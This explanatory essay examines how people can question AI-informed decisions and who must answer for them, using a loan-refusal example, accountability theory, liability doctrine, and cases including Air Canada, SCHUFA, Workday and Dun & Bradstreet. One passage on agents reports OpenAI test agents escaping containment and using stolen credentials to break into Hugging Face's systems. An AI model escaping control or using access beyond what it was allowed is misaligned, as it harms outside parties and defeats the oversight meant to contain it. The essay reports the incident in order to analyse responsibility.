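# Interrogability of AI systems: who can be questioned about a model's output, and how

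## What it means to question an AI system's output

Interrogability is the extent to which people can question someone or something about a specific output of an AI system, get answers, and check them. The word is rare. Most writers use related terms, mainly transparency, explainability, answerability and accountability, and do not always mean the same things by them. The issue comes up wherever organisations use AI to help make decisions about people, for instance in lending, hiring, medicine and policing.

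Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her details through a scoring model that it licenses from a software company. The model gives her 560 points, and the bank refuses her because it lends only to applicants with at least 620.

A model is a stored set of rules and numerical weights that turns inputs into an output. Usually nobody wrote the weights by hand. As Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, explains, a learning algorithm works through many past cases, picks up which inputs go with which outcomes, and keeps the result as a list of features with a weight for each. The model then applies those weights to new people. A scoring model returns a number, here an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay, with more points for safer borrowers. A language model returns text. An AI agent also carries out actions, such as sending a payment. (Political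 scientists use "agent" more widely, for anyone who acts on behalf of somebody else, and both senses turn up in writing on AI.)

The software company is the provider, because it supplies the system. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system on people, and the applicant is the affected person. The output is the score of 560, and the decision is the bank's refusal to lend. The same output can lead to different decisions, since a score of 560 would have led to a loan if the cut-off had been 550.

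### Five questions about one refusal

The applicant might ask any of the following, and each question sends her to a different source.

- **Were my data right?** The bank can show which inputs it fed into the model. Whether a debt listed under her name is really hers is a matter for her and the supposed creditor.
- **What counted against me?** Someone has to take the model and her inputs and work out how each input moved the score.
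- **Would the bank treat others alike?** This takes results for many applicants.
- **Who decided?** The answer lies in the bank's rules and the memories of its staff: who set the line at 620, and whether any employee looked at her file before the refusal went out.
- **Can it be changed?** She needs a person or body with the authority to change it.

The question about other applicants is the hardest to settle from her own file. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) shows what it takes, using an audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for employers. The company tested its models against the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which harm occurs if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Outside auditors then checked, among other things, whether the company had implemented that test correctly. In lending, if 60% of one group reached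 620 points and 45% of another did, the ratio would be 0.75 and the model would fail the test, but nobody could calculate that ratio from a single refusal.

*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) sets out six types of explanation for AI decisions, as classified by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute. Four of them closely match her questions: data, rationale (why the decision was made), fairness and responsibility. The other two cover how accurate and secure the system is and what effects it may have on people. None of the six changes the refusal. The responsibility explanation comes closest, because it includes whom to contact for a human review.

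### Accountability as a relationship

Several writers on algorithms use a definition of accountability from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but Busuioc considers the definition directly applicable to decisions that algorithms inform, and it fits the loan case fairly well.

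The actor is the bank. Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor as well as an individual, so the applicant can hold the bank to account without finding the employee who chose the cut-off. The forum is whoever can question the bank and judge its reply, which might be the applicant herself, an ombudsman (an independent official who looks into complaints), a regulator or a court. The bank's obligation may be legal or informal, as with a complaints policy it adopted voluntarily. The conduct is everything the bank did, from licensing this model and feeding it these data to setting the cut-off at 620 and refusing her.

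Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. "You scored 560 and we lend from 620" is a thin explanation of the refusal, but it doesn't justify it, because it leaves open why people with 560 points should go without a loan. To justify the refusal, the bank would need something like repayment figures for earlier borrowers with similar scores. The account also has to go to a particular forum. Bovens rules out propaganda and general information for the public, so the bank's web page about its commitment to responsible AI doesn't count.

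The forum must then be able to challenge the bank's answer as incomplete, or to accept that the bank used a certain factor but dispute that it should have. After that, the forum judges whether the refusal was sound. If it was not, the bank might have to make a new decision, pay compensation or a fine, or face bad publicity.

Writers disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. The sanction doesn't have to be imposed. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people, sometimes because a parliament can put pressure on the agency concerned. The forum therefore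 doesn't need its own power to punish. This matters to the applicant, who cannot fine a bank. The relationship still meets the definition if her complaint can lead to an ombudsman's finding, and the finding to a changed decision.

### Transparency, explanation, answerability, accountability

Williams and colleagues arrange these ideas in a rough order, each building on the ones before it. The loan example shows how an applicant can get through only part of this sequence. They also distinguish information an organisation volunteers ("push") from information others seek out ("pull").

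Transparency means that relevant information is available to whoever looks for it. If the bank publishes the source code of its scoring system, the applicant has transparency but still no explanation of her score. She probably cannot read the code, and even a programmer could not calculate her score of 560 from the code without the weights and her inputs. Williams and colleagues quote a finding by Kroll and colleagues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

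An explanation is a selection of the available information, put into a form that a particular person can use. Suppose a bank sends a customer a letter naming the factors that lowered her score the most, from an address that doesn't accept replies. She has an explanation, but nobody will answer her objection that one factor rests on a debt she never had. The bank also chose what went into the letter. Williams and colleagues discuss "reviewability" as a partial remedy, in which the organisation exposes what a reviewer needs to assess the system, so that the party giving the explanation does not alone decide what is relevant.

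Answerability means owing reasons in reply to questions and being able to give them, but usage varies. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* applies the word to the actor's duty to give reasons, while Bovens links it to the stage at which the forum interrogates the actor. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, split answerability into parts that are easier to test. The answering party must be able and willing to reveal its reasons, and the questioner must be entitled to them. A loan officer who truthfully tells an applicant that he went by the score, but doesn't know how the model produced it, is willing to give reasons but unable to. The software company may be able to explain the score but owe the applicant no reply.

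Answerability can also exist without accountability. Suppose the bank gives the applicant an hour with an analyst who knows the model well, goes through her file, answers all her questions and concedes that the model handles cases like hers badly. The analyst cannot change the decision, no outside body can make the bank reconsider, and the refusal stands. Williams and colleagues find that answerability is at the core of the definitions of accountability they survey, but they argue that duties to be transparent and to explain decisions have little effect in practice unless someone can hold an organisation to account for failing to meet them.

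Institutions do not always follow this order. Kun recounts how the Houston school district used a company's proprietary algorithm to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, then used the estimates to help decide dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software arrived at the estimates. The teachers therefore faced the consequences that go with accountability, imposed by a forum that could not explain its own measure. They won in court, and the district gave up the algorithm about a decade after introducing it.

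### The model, its words and the people around it

Someone who wants to question an output can turn to the model and its records, to the model's own words if it is a language model, or to people and institutions.

Questioning a model mostly means running it. An investigator can enter the applicant's data again and see whether the model returns 560, or change one input and see how far the score moves. *Interrogating the Black Box* (2021) develops a formal version of this for checking whether an opaque system complies with a policy. It proposes "asking" the system through a structured dialogue that extracts information about its behaviour, then using a formal model of argument to evaluate that behaviour against the policy. The paper also notes that a learning system may return different outputs for identical inputs at different times. If the bank has updated its model since the refusal, a test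 of the new version is poor evidence about the old score. The investigator then needs the decision record, meaning the stored inputs, model version, settings, output and human actions needed to reconstruct the case.

A user can also ask a language model "why?" and receive a fluent reply. That reply is another output, and Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI?* warns that it may bear no reliable relation to the computation behind the original one. The bank's scoring model returns only numbers, so it cannot give such a reply. The bank could add a language model to talk to customers, but that model would not have computed the score, and its explanations could be no better than the records the bank had connected to it.

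Some questions about an output can't be answered by examining the model. The weights don't show why the bank set its cutoff at 620 rather than 600. When software informs a human decision, Busuioc separates two questions that need examination: how the system reached its output, and what role the output played in the decision. Answering the second requires asking the staff or reading what they wrote down at the time. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, a practitioner says the real liability arises when outputs affect people or money and nobody present can explain why the model returned them.

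### Why the model cannot be the accountable party

Kun tests AI against three requirements. A forum must be able to request information from an agent about its actions (deciding who gets a loan, for example), discuss that information with the agent, and sanction the agent. He concludes that in too many cases today's AI meets none of the three.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong for language models, since anyone can hold a discussion of sorts with one. Sanctioning a model is much harder. The bank could retrain the scoring model or switch it off, but Kun distinguishes such changes from sanctions. He describes accountability as a chain of states. A person delegates a task to an AI; a forum requests an explanation, gets a response, debates it, passes judgement and imposes a sanction; and an update to the AI follows. Formally, this is a Markov chain, in which each move between states has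 a probability, so the forum can also go back for more information before it judges. The sanction is meant to compel somebody to make the update. The bank and the software company have money, licences and reputations to lose over the applicant's case, but the scoring model does not.

Bovens also requires an obligation, and the model has none to the applicant. It did not choose the cut-off and has no conduct of its own to justify. Kun's positive account of accountable AI reflects this by having the forum put its questions *about* the AI to a "responsible party".

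Busuioc reaches the same conclusion from another premise. She argues that because algorithms are not sentient, responsibility lies with the humans who supply, adopt and use them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* likewise holds that statistical models are not morally responsible, and concludes that a chain of human answerability has to run through the whole project. Bovens's definition supports the conclusion better because it needs no premise about minds. A bank is not sentient either, but it can be an actor because the law gives it duties and property, and because a court can summon its officers. A scoring model has no legal duties, property or officers, and making it more capable would not give it any.

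A party that owes an account can arguably still use a machine to deliver part of it, and a conversational system may do this better than a letter. Kropf's *Should Care Robots Answer?* divides answerability into a subjective side (the actor's own reasons and justifications) and an objective side (comprehensibility). A machine might help with comprehensibility even if it has no reasons of its own.

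*Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) presents a prototype chatbot built around a real case. Kathryn, a hospital patient with endometriosis, was receiving opioid medication when a member of staff told her it would stop, without giving a reason. She later discovered that an automated system had given her a high risk score for addiction because opioids prescribed for her pets appeared under her name. The chatbot takes a patient like her through three stages. It first explains the decision from a store of information, and passes questions it cannot answer to people in the organisation. It then handles requests to change the decision, and finally requests for a remedy. It matches what the patient types to a fixed set of purposes, so a message saying the information is wrong leads to a human representative.

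In the worked example, the hospital verifies the error, restarts the treatment and makes Kathryn an offer, which she accepts. The example is scripted. The real Kathryn had no such tool, and the team still planned to run simulations with different kinds of user. Even in the script, the chatbot retrieves and relays information while the hospital checks and decides. This is consistent with the team's own view, as the University of Edinburgh's *Making systems answer*, on the project behind the prototype, accepts that AI does not meet the conditions for being held accountable. Kun too would like more discussion between AI systems and their users, but he notes that researchers have rarely measured what the discussion stage contributes even among human officials, so how much a chatbot would add to it is unknown.

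Before a chatbot of this kind can be used, someone also has to decide which organisation is responsible for answering. In Kathryn's case that was far from clear, because the hospital was using another company's product, and that company was receiving her data from the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers.

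## Finding who must answer for an output

Like Kathryn, the loan applicant has to work out which organisation should answer to her. One way is to follow the output from the source of its data to the person who acted on it, and write down what each party chose, knows and can change.

Suppose two more companies took part in the refusal. A credit reference agency sold the bank its records of the applicant's debts, and an IT contractor connected the licensed model to the bank's application form. The contractor is an integrator, a firm that assembles other firms' components into a working system. An ombudsman looking into the refusal might draw up something like this:

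| Party | What it chose | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reference agency (data supplier) | Which creditors' reports to accept, and how to match them to people | Where the entry for the disputed debt came from | The entry |
| Software company (model provider) | The training data, the inputs, and what the model predicts | How it trained the model, and how accurate the model was in tests | The model, for all its customers |
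| IT contractor (integrator) | Which box on the form feeds which input, and what happens if a box is blank | How its code converts the data on the way | The connection |
| Bank (deployer) | This model, the cut-off of 620, and whether staff review refusals | How earlier borrowers with similar scores repaid | The cut-off and this refusal |
| Loan officer (person who acted) | Whether to confirm the refusal or refer it upwards | What was on the screen that day | This refusal, if the bank's rules allow an override |

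The party that knows the most about a problem is often not the one that can fix it. The software company understands the model best, but the bank is the one that can lend the applicant money. She should therefore start with the bank, which should get whatever it needs from the others. If a party replies "that wasn't us", the ombudsman should ask who it was and which record shows it. It also matters if nobody can fill in a cell. If no one knows what the contractor's code does with a blank income box, the bank may have been refusing people for a reason it doesn't know about.

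*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) gives three explanations for gaps like this. Companies may hide details to protect commercial interests (intentional opacity). Even technically literate people may not understand the mathematics (intrinsic opacity). Or staff may have failed to record how they bought, set up or used the system, because they didn't realise anyone would need to know (unwitting opacity). A court order can force a company to disclose details it has hidden, but only if someone recorded them.

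How much a party has to answer for also depends on what it could know. *Explainability matters* (2025), on liability in healthcare, contrasts an opaque "Oracle" with an "AI Colleague" whose conclusions a doctor can review like another doctor's diagnosis. It argues that the parties' liability differs between the two. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who sees only a score of 560 has less to answer for than one who can see that a single disputed debt put the applicant below the cutoff.

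### Four barriers to an answer

The table assumes that the parties will co-operate. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, described four reasons why often nobody answers for harm from computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, argues that machine learning makes all four worse.

Nissenbaum uses the term "many hands" for the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contributed. This difficulty was already serious with ordinary software, where separate teams write separate modules and rely on other companies' code and hardware. Machine learning adds people who define the task, select the data, choose the type of model, compare trained versions and monitor the one in use. Developers also build on trained models that many people at other companies helped make. Cooper and colleagues give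 the example of bias, which can enter with the choice of dataset and grow when someone later picks the "best" model. They still regard tracing harm through reused models as a solvable technical problem.

"Bugs" are a barrier because people treat them as inevitable, so no one has to answer for them. For hand-written programs this was often just an excuse, but it is more plausible for machine learning, because a model makes mistakes even when it works as its developers expected. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy. If it misses someone's cancer, the developers can say that the mistake falls within the 6% error rate they had predicted. I don't think this is much of a defense, since somebody decided that 94% was good enough for use on patients and that nobody needed to check the negatives.

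People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet, which helps cause a shooting but has no intentions. Calling systems "intelligent" encourages the mistake, and so does the randomness in training. Changing only the order of the training examples can produce a tumour detector that behaves differently, so a missed tumour may look like bad luck. Cooper and colleagues point out that if nobody accepts a developer's excuse that an error was a bug, the developer can say instead that the model was performing within its specification.

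The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights over their software, while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for what it does. Vendors of machine-learning systems now cite trade secrets when they refuse independent audits. Manufacturers also blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. In the loan case, the software company's contract might make the bank solely responsible for lending decisions and also forbid it to inspect the model. The bank would then have to give the applicant reasons it had no way to get.

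These barriers can weaken once people regard an error as avoidable, because they can then reasonably ask who failed to avoid it. For example, Cooper and colleagues note that researchers mostly traced unfair discrimination to biased or unbalanced training data and tried to correct for it. Researchers could instead have dismissed it as an unavoidable property of statistical models.

### Who is to blame, and who must pay

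*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who has to compensate the victim, which people tend to confuse. It argues that the questions require different information and that an answer to one doesn't imply an answer to the other.

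Suppose the false debt leads to the refusal, and the applicant borrows elsewhere at an extra cost of £900. To blame someone, she needs to find a fault, such as the agency carelessly matching the debt to her or the bank ignoring her when she reported it. The survey in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes a useful test of whether a party should have prevented the harm because of its role, a promise or a prior warning. A letter from the applicant to the bank about the debt would count as a warning.

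Compensation may require much less. Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody shows that it did anything wrong. Cooper and colleagues favour this for harms that many people contributed to, and would hold whoever is best able to prevent the harm liable. Some schemes go further and can pay without a decision on what caused the harm. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that the US fund for vaccine injuries makes about 60% of its awards by settling claims, without the government deciding whether a vaccine caused the injury.

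The conference paper also examines whether the opacity of machine-learning models prevents people from assigning blame or compensation. I think this depends mainly on what the claimant has to prove. Under strict liability, she doesn't need to show why the model weighted debts as it did. If she has to prove that a particular design choice was negligent and led to her score, opacity is a serious obstacle. Hilbert gives the example of a health chatbot that returns dangerous misinformation. The harm was foreseeable, but nobody can trace it to a specific parameter or setting. His remedy is to presume that the system was defective and make the company show that it took adequate care.

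Many faults lie outside the model, though. If the bank never checked whose debt it was, the bank was careless even if the model is opaque. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, similarly argues that debate about algorithmic accountability focuses too narrowly on algorithms and their opacity, and that accountability is a social practice.

Strict liability is only a limited solution. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), US courts adopted it for defective products because consumers struggled to prove that manufacturers had been negligent, but the doctrine then moved back towards negligence. Someone who complains about a product's design now has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The paper describes strict liability as viable for AI, and possibly desirable for physical harm, but a refused loan causes no physical harm. An applicant who mainly wants to know what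 happened could also win £900, and the payment may end the dispute before anyone has explained the output.

### Where courts and tribunals have placed the duty

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight to the funeral. The chatbot's reply was that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the refund. It later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Business Law Today recounts that the airline also said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

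Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which found it liable for negligent misrepresentation in 2024. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, this required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that he relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

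None of the five elements required anyone to explain how the chatbot produced the wrong policy. The tribunal could find fault by looking at what the airline had done, which supports the view that an opaque model doesn't always prevent blame. The decision is weak evidence about harder cases, however. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The sum was small, and the airline had put the chatbot on its own website.

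In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which one company produced a score and another acted on it (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weightings secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score automatically is itself an automated decision about a person if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with them. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was insufficient.

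Under the judgment, the duties attached to automated decisions, including giving people certain information, can apply to the company that calculates the score. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from the lender, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but wouldn't have had to explain it.

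It doesn't apply to every supplier. SCHUFA produced the scores itself and sent them to lenders. In the loan example, the bank produces the score by running a model it has licensed. The software company would be closer to SCHUFA's position if the bank sent it each application and received a score back.

A case against Workday, a US company that supplies software for screening job applicants, raises the same issue in employment. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the software, and every employer rejected him. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) records his allegation that Workday's tools discriminated against him and similar applicants by race, age and disability. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) reports Workday's response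 that its software only evaluates qualifications and that the employer chooses.

The court let the case go ahead in July 2024. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises the reasoning. Workday wasn't an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, so it might be their agent.

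On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin rejected this, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, because under a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the law regulates. If the plaintiffs prove their allegations, Workday could therefore be liable even if no employer was.

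These rulings decided what the plaintiffs may argue, and no court has yet found that the tools discriminated. In July 2026 Mealey's, a legal news service, reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* that the judge had refused to let Workday appeal on the age claim before the case ended, and that the exchange of evidence was continuing.

That exchange shows that a party that must answer for a system can still withhold some of the best evidence about it. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's data from testing its tools for bias. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge denied the request, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

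In Montgomery's view, Air Canada and Workday both attribute the decision to someone or something else. The airline blamed the system, while Workday points to the human employer. UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, has taken a position like Workday's over nH Predict, an algorithm that families allege denied care to elderly patients. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports that the company says the tool was only a clinical guide.

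I think Air Canada's defence is worse than Workday's. A chatbot cannot owe anyone a refund, so Air Canada's argument fails whatever the facts. Workday's could be true of some employers and false of others. If recruiters read the applications and often overrode the software, the employer did choose. If they almost never did, the software's output was deciding the outcome in practice, and it would be unfair to blame the recruiter who clicked "reject". The SCHUFA test depends on much the same evidence.

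### Following intention through the pipeline

Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media and AI, thinks a single principle lies behind such cases, which is that responsibility should follow human intention. He argues that every machine-learning system starts with an objective that people chose. He divides what follows into layers of training, deployment, use, and a continuing duty to watch for harm and correct it. At each layer, an investigator asks whether the conduct was a given party's, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility that party should bear.

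The more specifically a party intended the result, the more responsible it is. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The model's developer chose the process that made some words more likely than others, though not the words a given user received. The developer therefore answers for the foreseeable risks of that process.

Hilbert's method works quite well for part of the loan case. It puts the bank first, which seems right. We learn little about this applicant from the software company's choice to predict repayment. The bank's choice was far more specific, since a cut-off of 620 is an instruction to refuse everyone who scores 560.

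It does worse with the false debt, because nobody intended to put it under her name. The layers also have no obvious place for a company that supplies data about the applicant rather than training data. Hilbert could reply that he grades parties by what they knew or should have known. But then responsibility would depend mostly on carelessness, and intention would only identify the candidates. There will be many candidates, because people make choices at every layer of every system. Hilbert divides responsibility among them in proportion to how far each party's intent shaped the output. He doesn't say how to measure that, and he accepts that courts need clearer precedents.

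His claim that the courts are converging also needs a correction. He says that in the Workday case, a company that deployed AI was liable for its agent's conduct. The court has not held anyone liable. Workday is the vendor and the alleged agent, and the employers deployed its software.

*Operational Agency* (2026) looks in the AI system itself for evidence of what was foreseeable, including the system's ability to predict outcomes and the knowledge in its training data. It compares this evidence to the internal risk assessments that courts use in cases against manufacturers. The comparison seems weak to me for training data. Employees write and read a risk assessment, whereas a large language model's training data describe so many kinds of harm that almost anything would count as foreseeable. A logged prediction that somebody at the company could have read before the harm is much better evidence.

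### When an agent acts and several companies are involved

An agent's action can be both the output and the decision. If a bank's agent rejects a loan application and sends the letter, there may be no loan officer to list in the last row of the table. In that case, the row should list whoever gave the agent its goal and permissions.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents with some safety controls switched off. The agents escaped containment and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, an unrelated AI company. Hilbert puts the number of recovered actions at roughly 17,600 over four and a half days. Finding who must answer is easy here, because OpenAI built the model, set the task and switched off the controls. It would be hopeless to ask OpenAI to justify each action, but it can reasonably be expected to explain why it gave the agents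 that goal and relied on that containment.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) supports asking who must answer for an output. It argues that the person on whose behalf an agent acts should be able to state the agent's agenda as reasons and must justify it when asked. This person first owes an answer, and is open to blame only if the answer fails.

It is harder to find who must answer for an output when agents from several companies work together. For example, a mortgage broker's agent might collect an applicant's bank statements through a data company's service and fill in her application, but enter her monthly income in the box for annual income. The bank's agent, which runs on another developer's model, then reads the form and rejects her. Each system may have done roughly what its owner expected, and the error lies in the information passed between them. Each company has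 only its own logs, so none can see the whole sequence.

The ombudsman would need a row for each company, with added entries for what the company received from the previous system, what it passed on, and whether it checked either. The broker should answer for the wrong figure. The bank should answer for letting an agent reject someone on a figure that it could have compared with the statements. The model developers are probably the last who should answer, since they may not have known about this use, but they may still have to. Hilbert notes that in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, Google remained a defendant even though it didn't deploy the chatbot, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks.

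If the logs don't show each company's share of the responsibility, a legal rule can determine who bears the uncertainty. Hilbert suggests borrowing from US law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor is liable for its share and has to prove any claim that it owes less. This seems to suit chains of agents, since it puts the burden of proof on the companies that hold the logs.

A rule like that still needs a company to apply to. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) predicts more cases in which nobody can identify an agent's owner, and suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself accountable. Hilbert thinks this is unnecessary because human intentions always lie behind the system. He may be right, but that doesn't help a victim who can't find out whose intentions they were. Sanctioning the agent wouldn't get her an explanation either. The companies that host the agent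 or process its payments are better targets, because they may have records of who set it up and can cut it off.

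## What the law entitles an affected person to ask

The applicant should put her questions to the bank first. How much the bank must tell her depends on which country's law applies, and often on whether an employee or an automated system made the decision. US credit law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons in either case. European data protection law can entitle her to much more, including an explanation of how the scoring worked, but mainly when no human took a real part in the refusal.

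### Reasons for a refusal under US credit law

Two federal statutes cover her case. One, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), is an anti-discrimination law that applies to the lender. If the bank turns her down, it must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must either give its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

The reasons have to be specific. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) explains that a lender cannot just cite its internal policies or tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. A bank that said only "You scored 560 and we lend from 620" would therefore break the rule. It would have to name whatever lowered the score, such as debts that were too large for her income.

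The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) deals with where the data came from. If the bank relied even partly on a credit report, it has to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If she disputes something, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. This may help her more than the bank's reasons do, because "Your debts are too large" could accurately describe what the model did without revealing that one of the debts belongs to somebody else.

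Neither statute obliges the bank to explain how the model weighs its inputs, or to have anyone reconsider the refusal.

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, confirmed in a circular that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants the same specific reasons for a refusal as any other lender (CFPB, 2022). Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that a lender may therefore violate ECOA by using a model whose refusals it can't explain.

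The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 documents that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The bureau's withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not question the documents' conclusions.

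The duty to give reasons comes from ECOA and the regulation under it, and neither has an exception for complicated models, so a lender would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to give vaguer reasons. But the applicant no longer has the regulator's statement to quote to the bank, and the regulator may be less willing to act on her complaint.

### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

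The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU use personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

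Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. She puts the request to the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use the data. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it did.

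An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the company had already told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling.

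The score the company disclosed to CK showed that her credit standing was very good, and the company stated that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the operator had received an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court hearing her next challenge saw clear signs that the company's explanation was false. It asked the CJEU how much the company had to disclose, and whether CK had to be able to check it.

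The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. CK could require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the calculation was.

The company could not satisfy this duty with "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The loan applicant couldn't easily tell from forty pages of model weights whether the disputed debt had mattered. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a simpler explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have produced a different result. "Without this debt you would have scored 635" is one such counterfactual explanation. The Court did not require this form.

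The judgment is less helpful to someone who suspects that the explanation is untrue. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed what CK would need:

- the data about her that went into each factor
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers

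The last item would have let her check whether people with similar data got similar scores. The CJEU did not give her a right to all this. She can see her own data and the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet made for the operator, and the company has to explain why that profile differed from the result it showed her. An invented explanation would be unlawful, because it wouldn't describe the procedure "actually applied". But CK would have little to test it against, and a court or regulator would probably have to find out that it was invented.

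The process was also very slow for a €10 contract. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). So more than five years after CK won in Austria, her case went back to the court in Vienna, which had to work out what the company must tell her.

For the loan applicant, the main weakness of this right is its link to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer really considered her file, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and the bank can argue that Article 15(1)(h) doesn't either. She could reply that under Article 15(1)(h) the controller owes the information "at least in those cases", which leaves some room to argue for it in others. She could also cite the SCHUFA ruling, under which producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly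 on it.

### When the answer is a trade secret

Austrian law helped Dun & Bradstreet because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that EU law precludes such a rule, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case and a national parliament cannot fix the result beforehand.

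A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see, which could be all of it, part of it or a version that leaves the secret out. The GDPR allows such interests to limit an answer, but they should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

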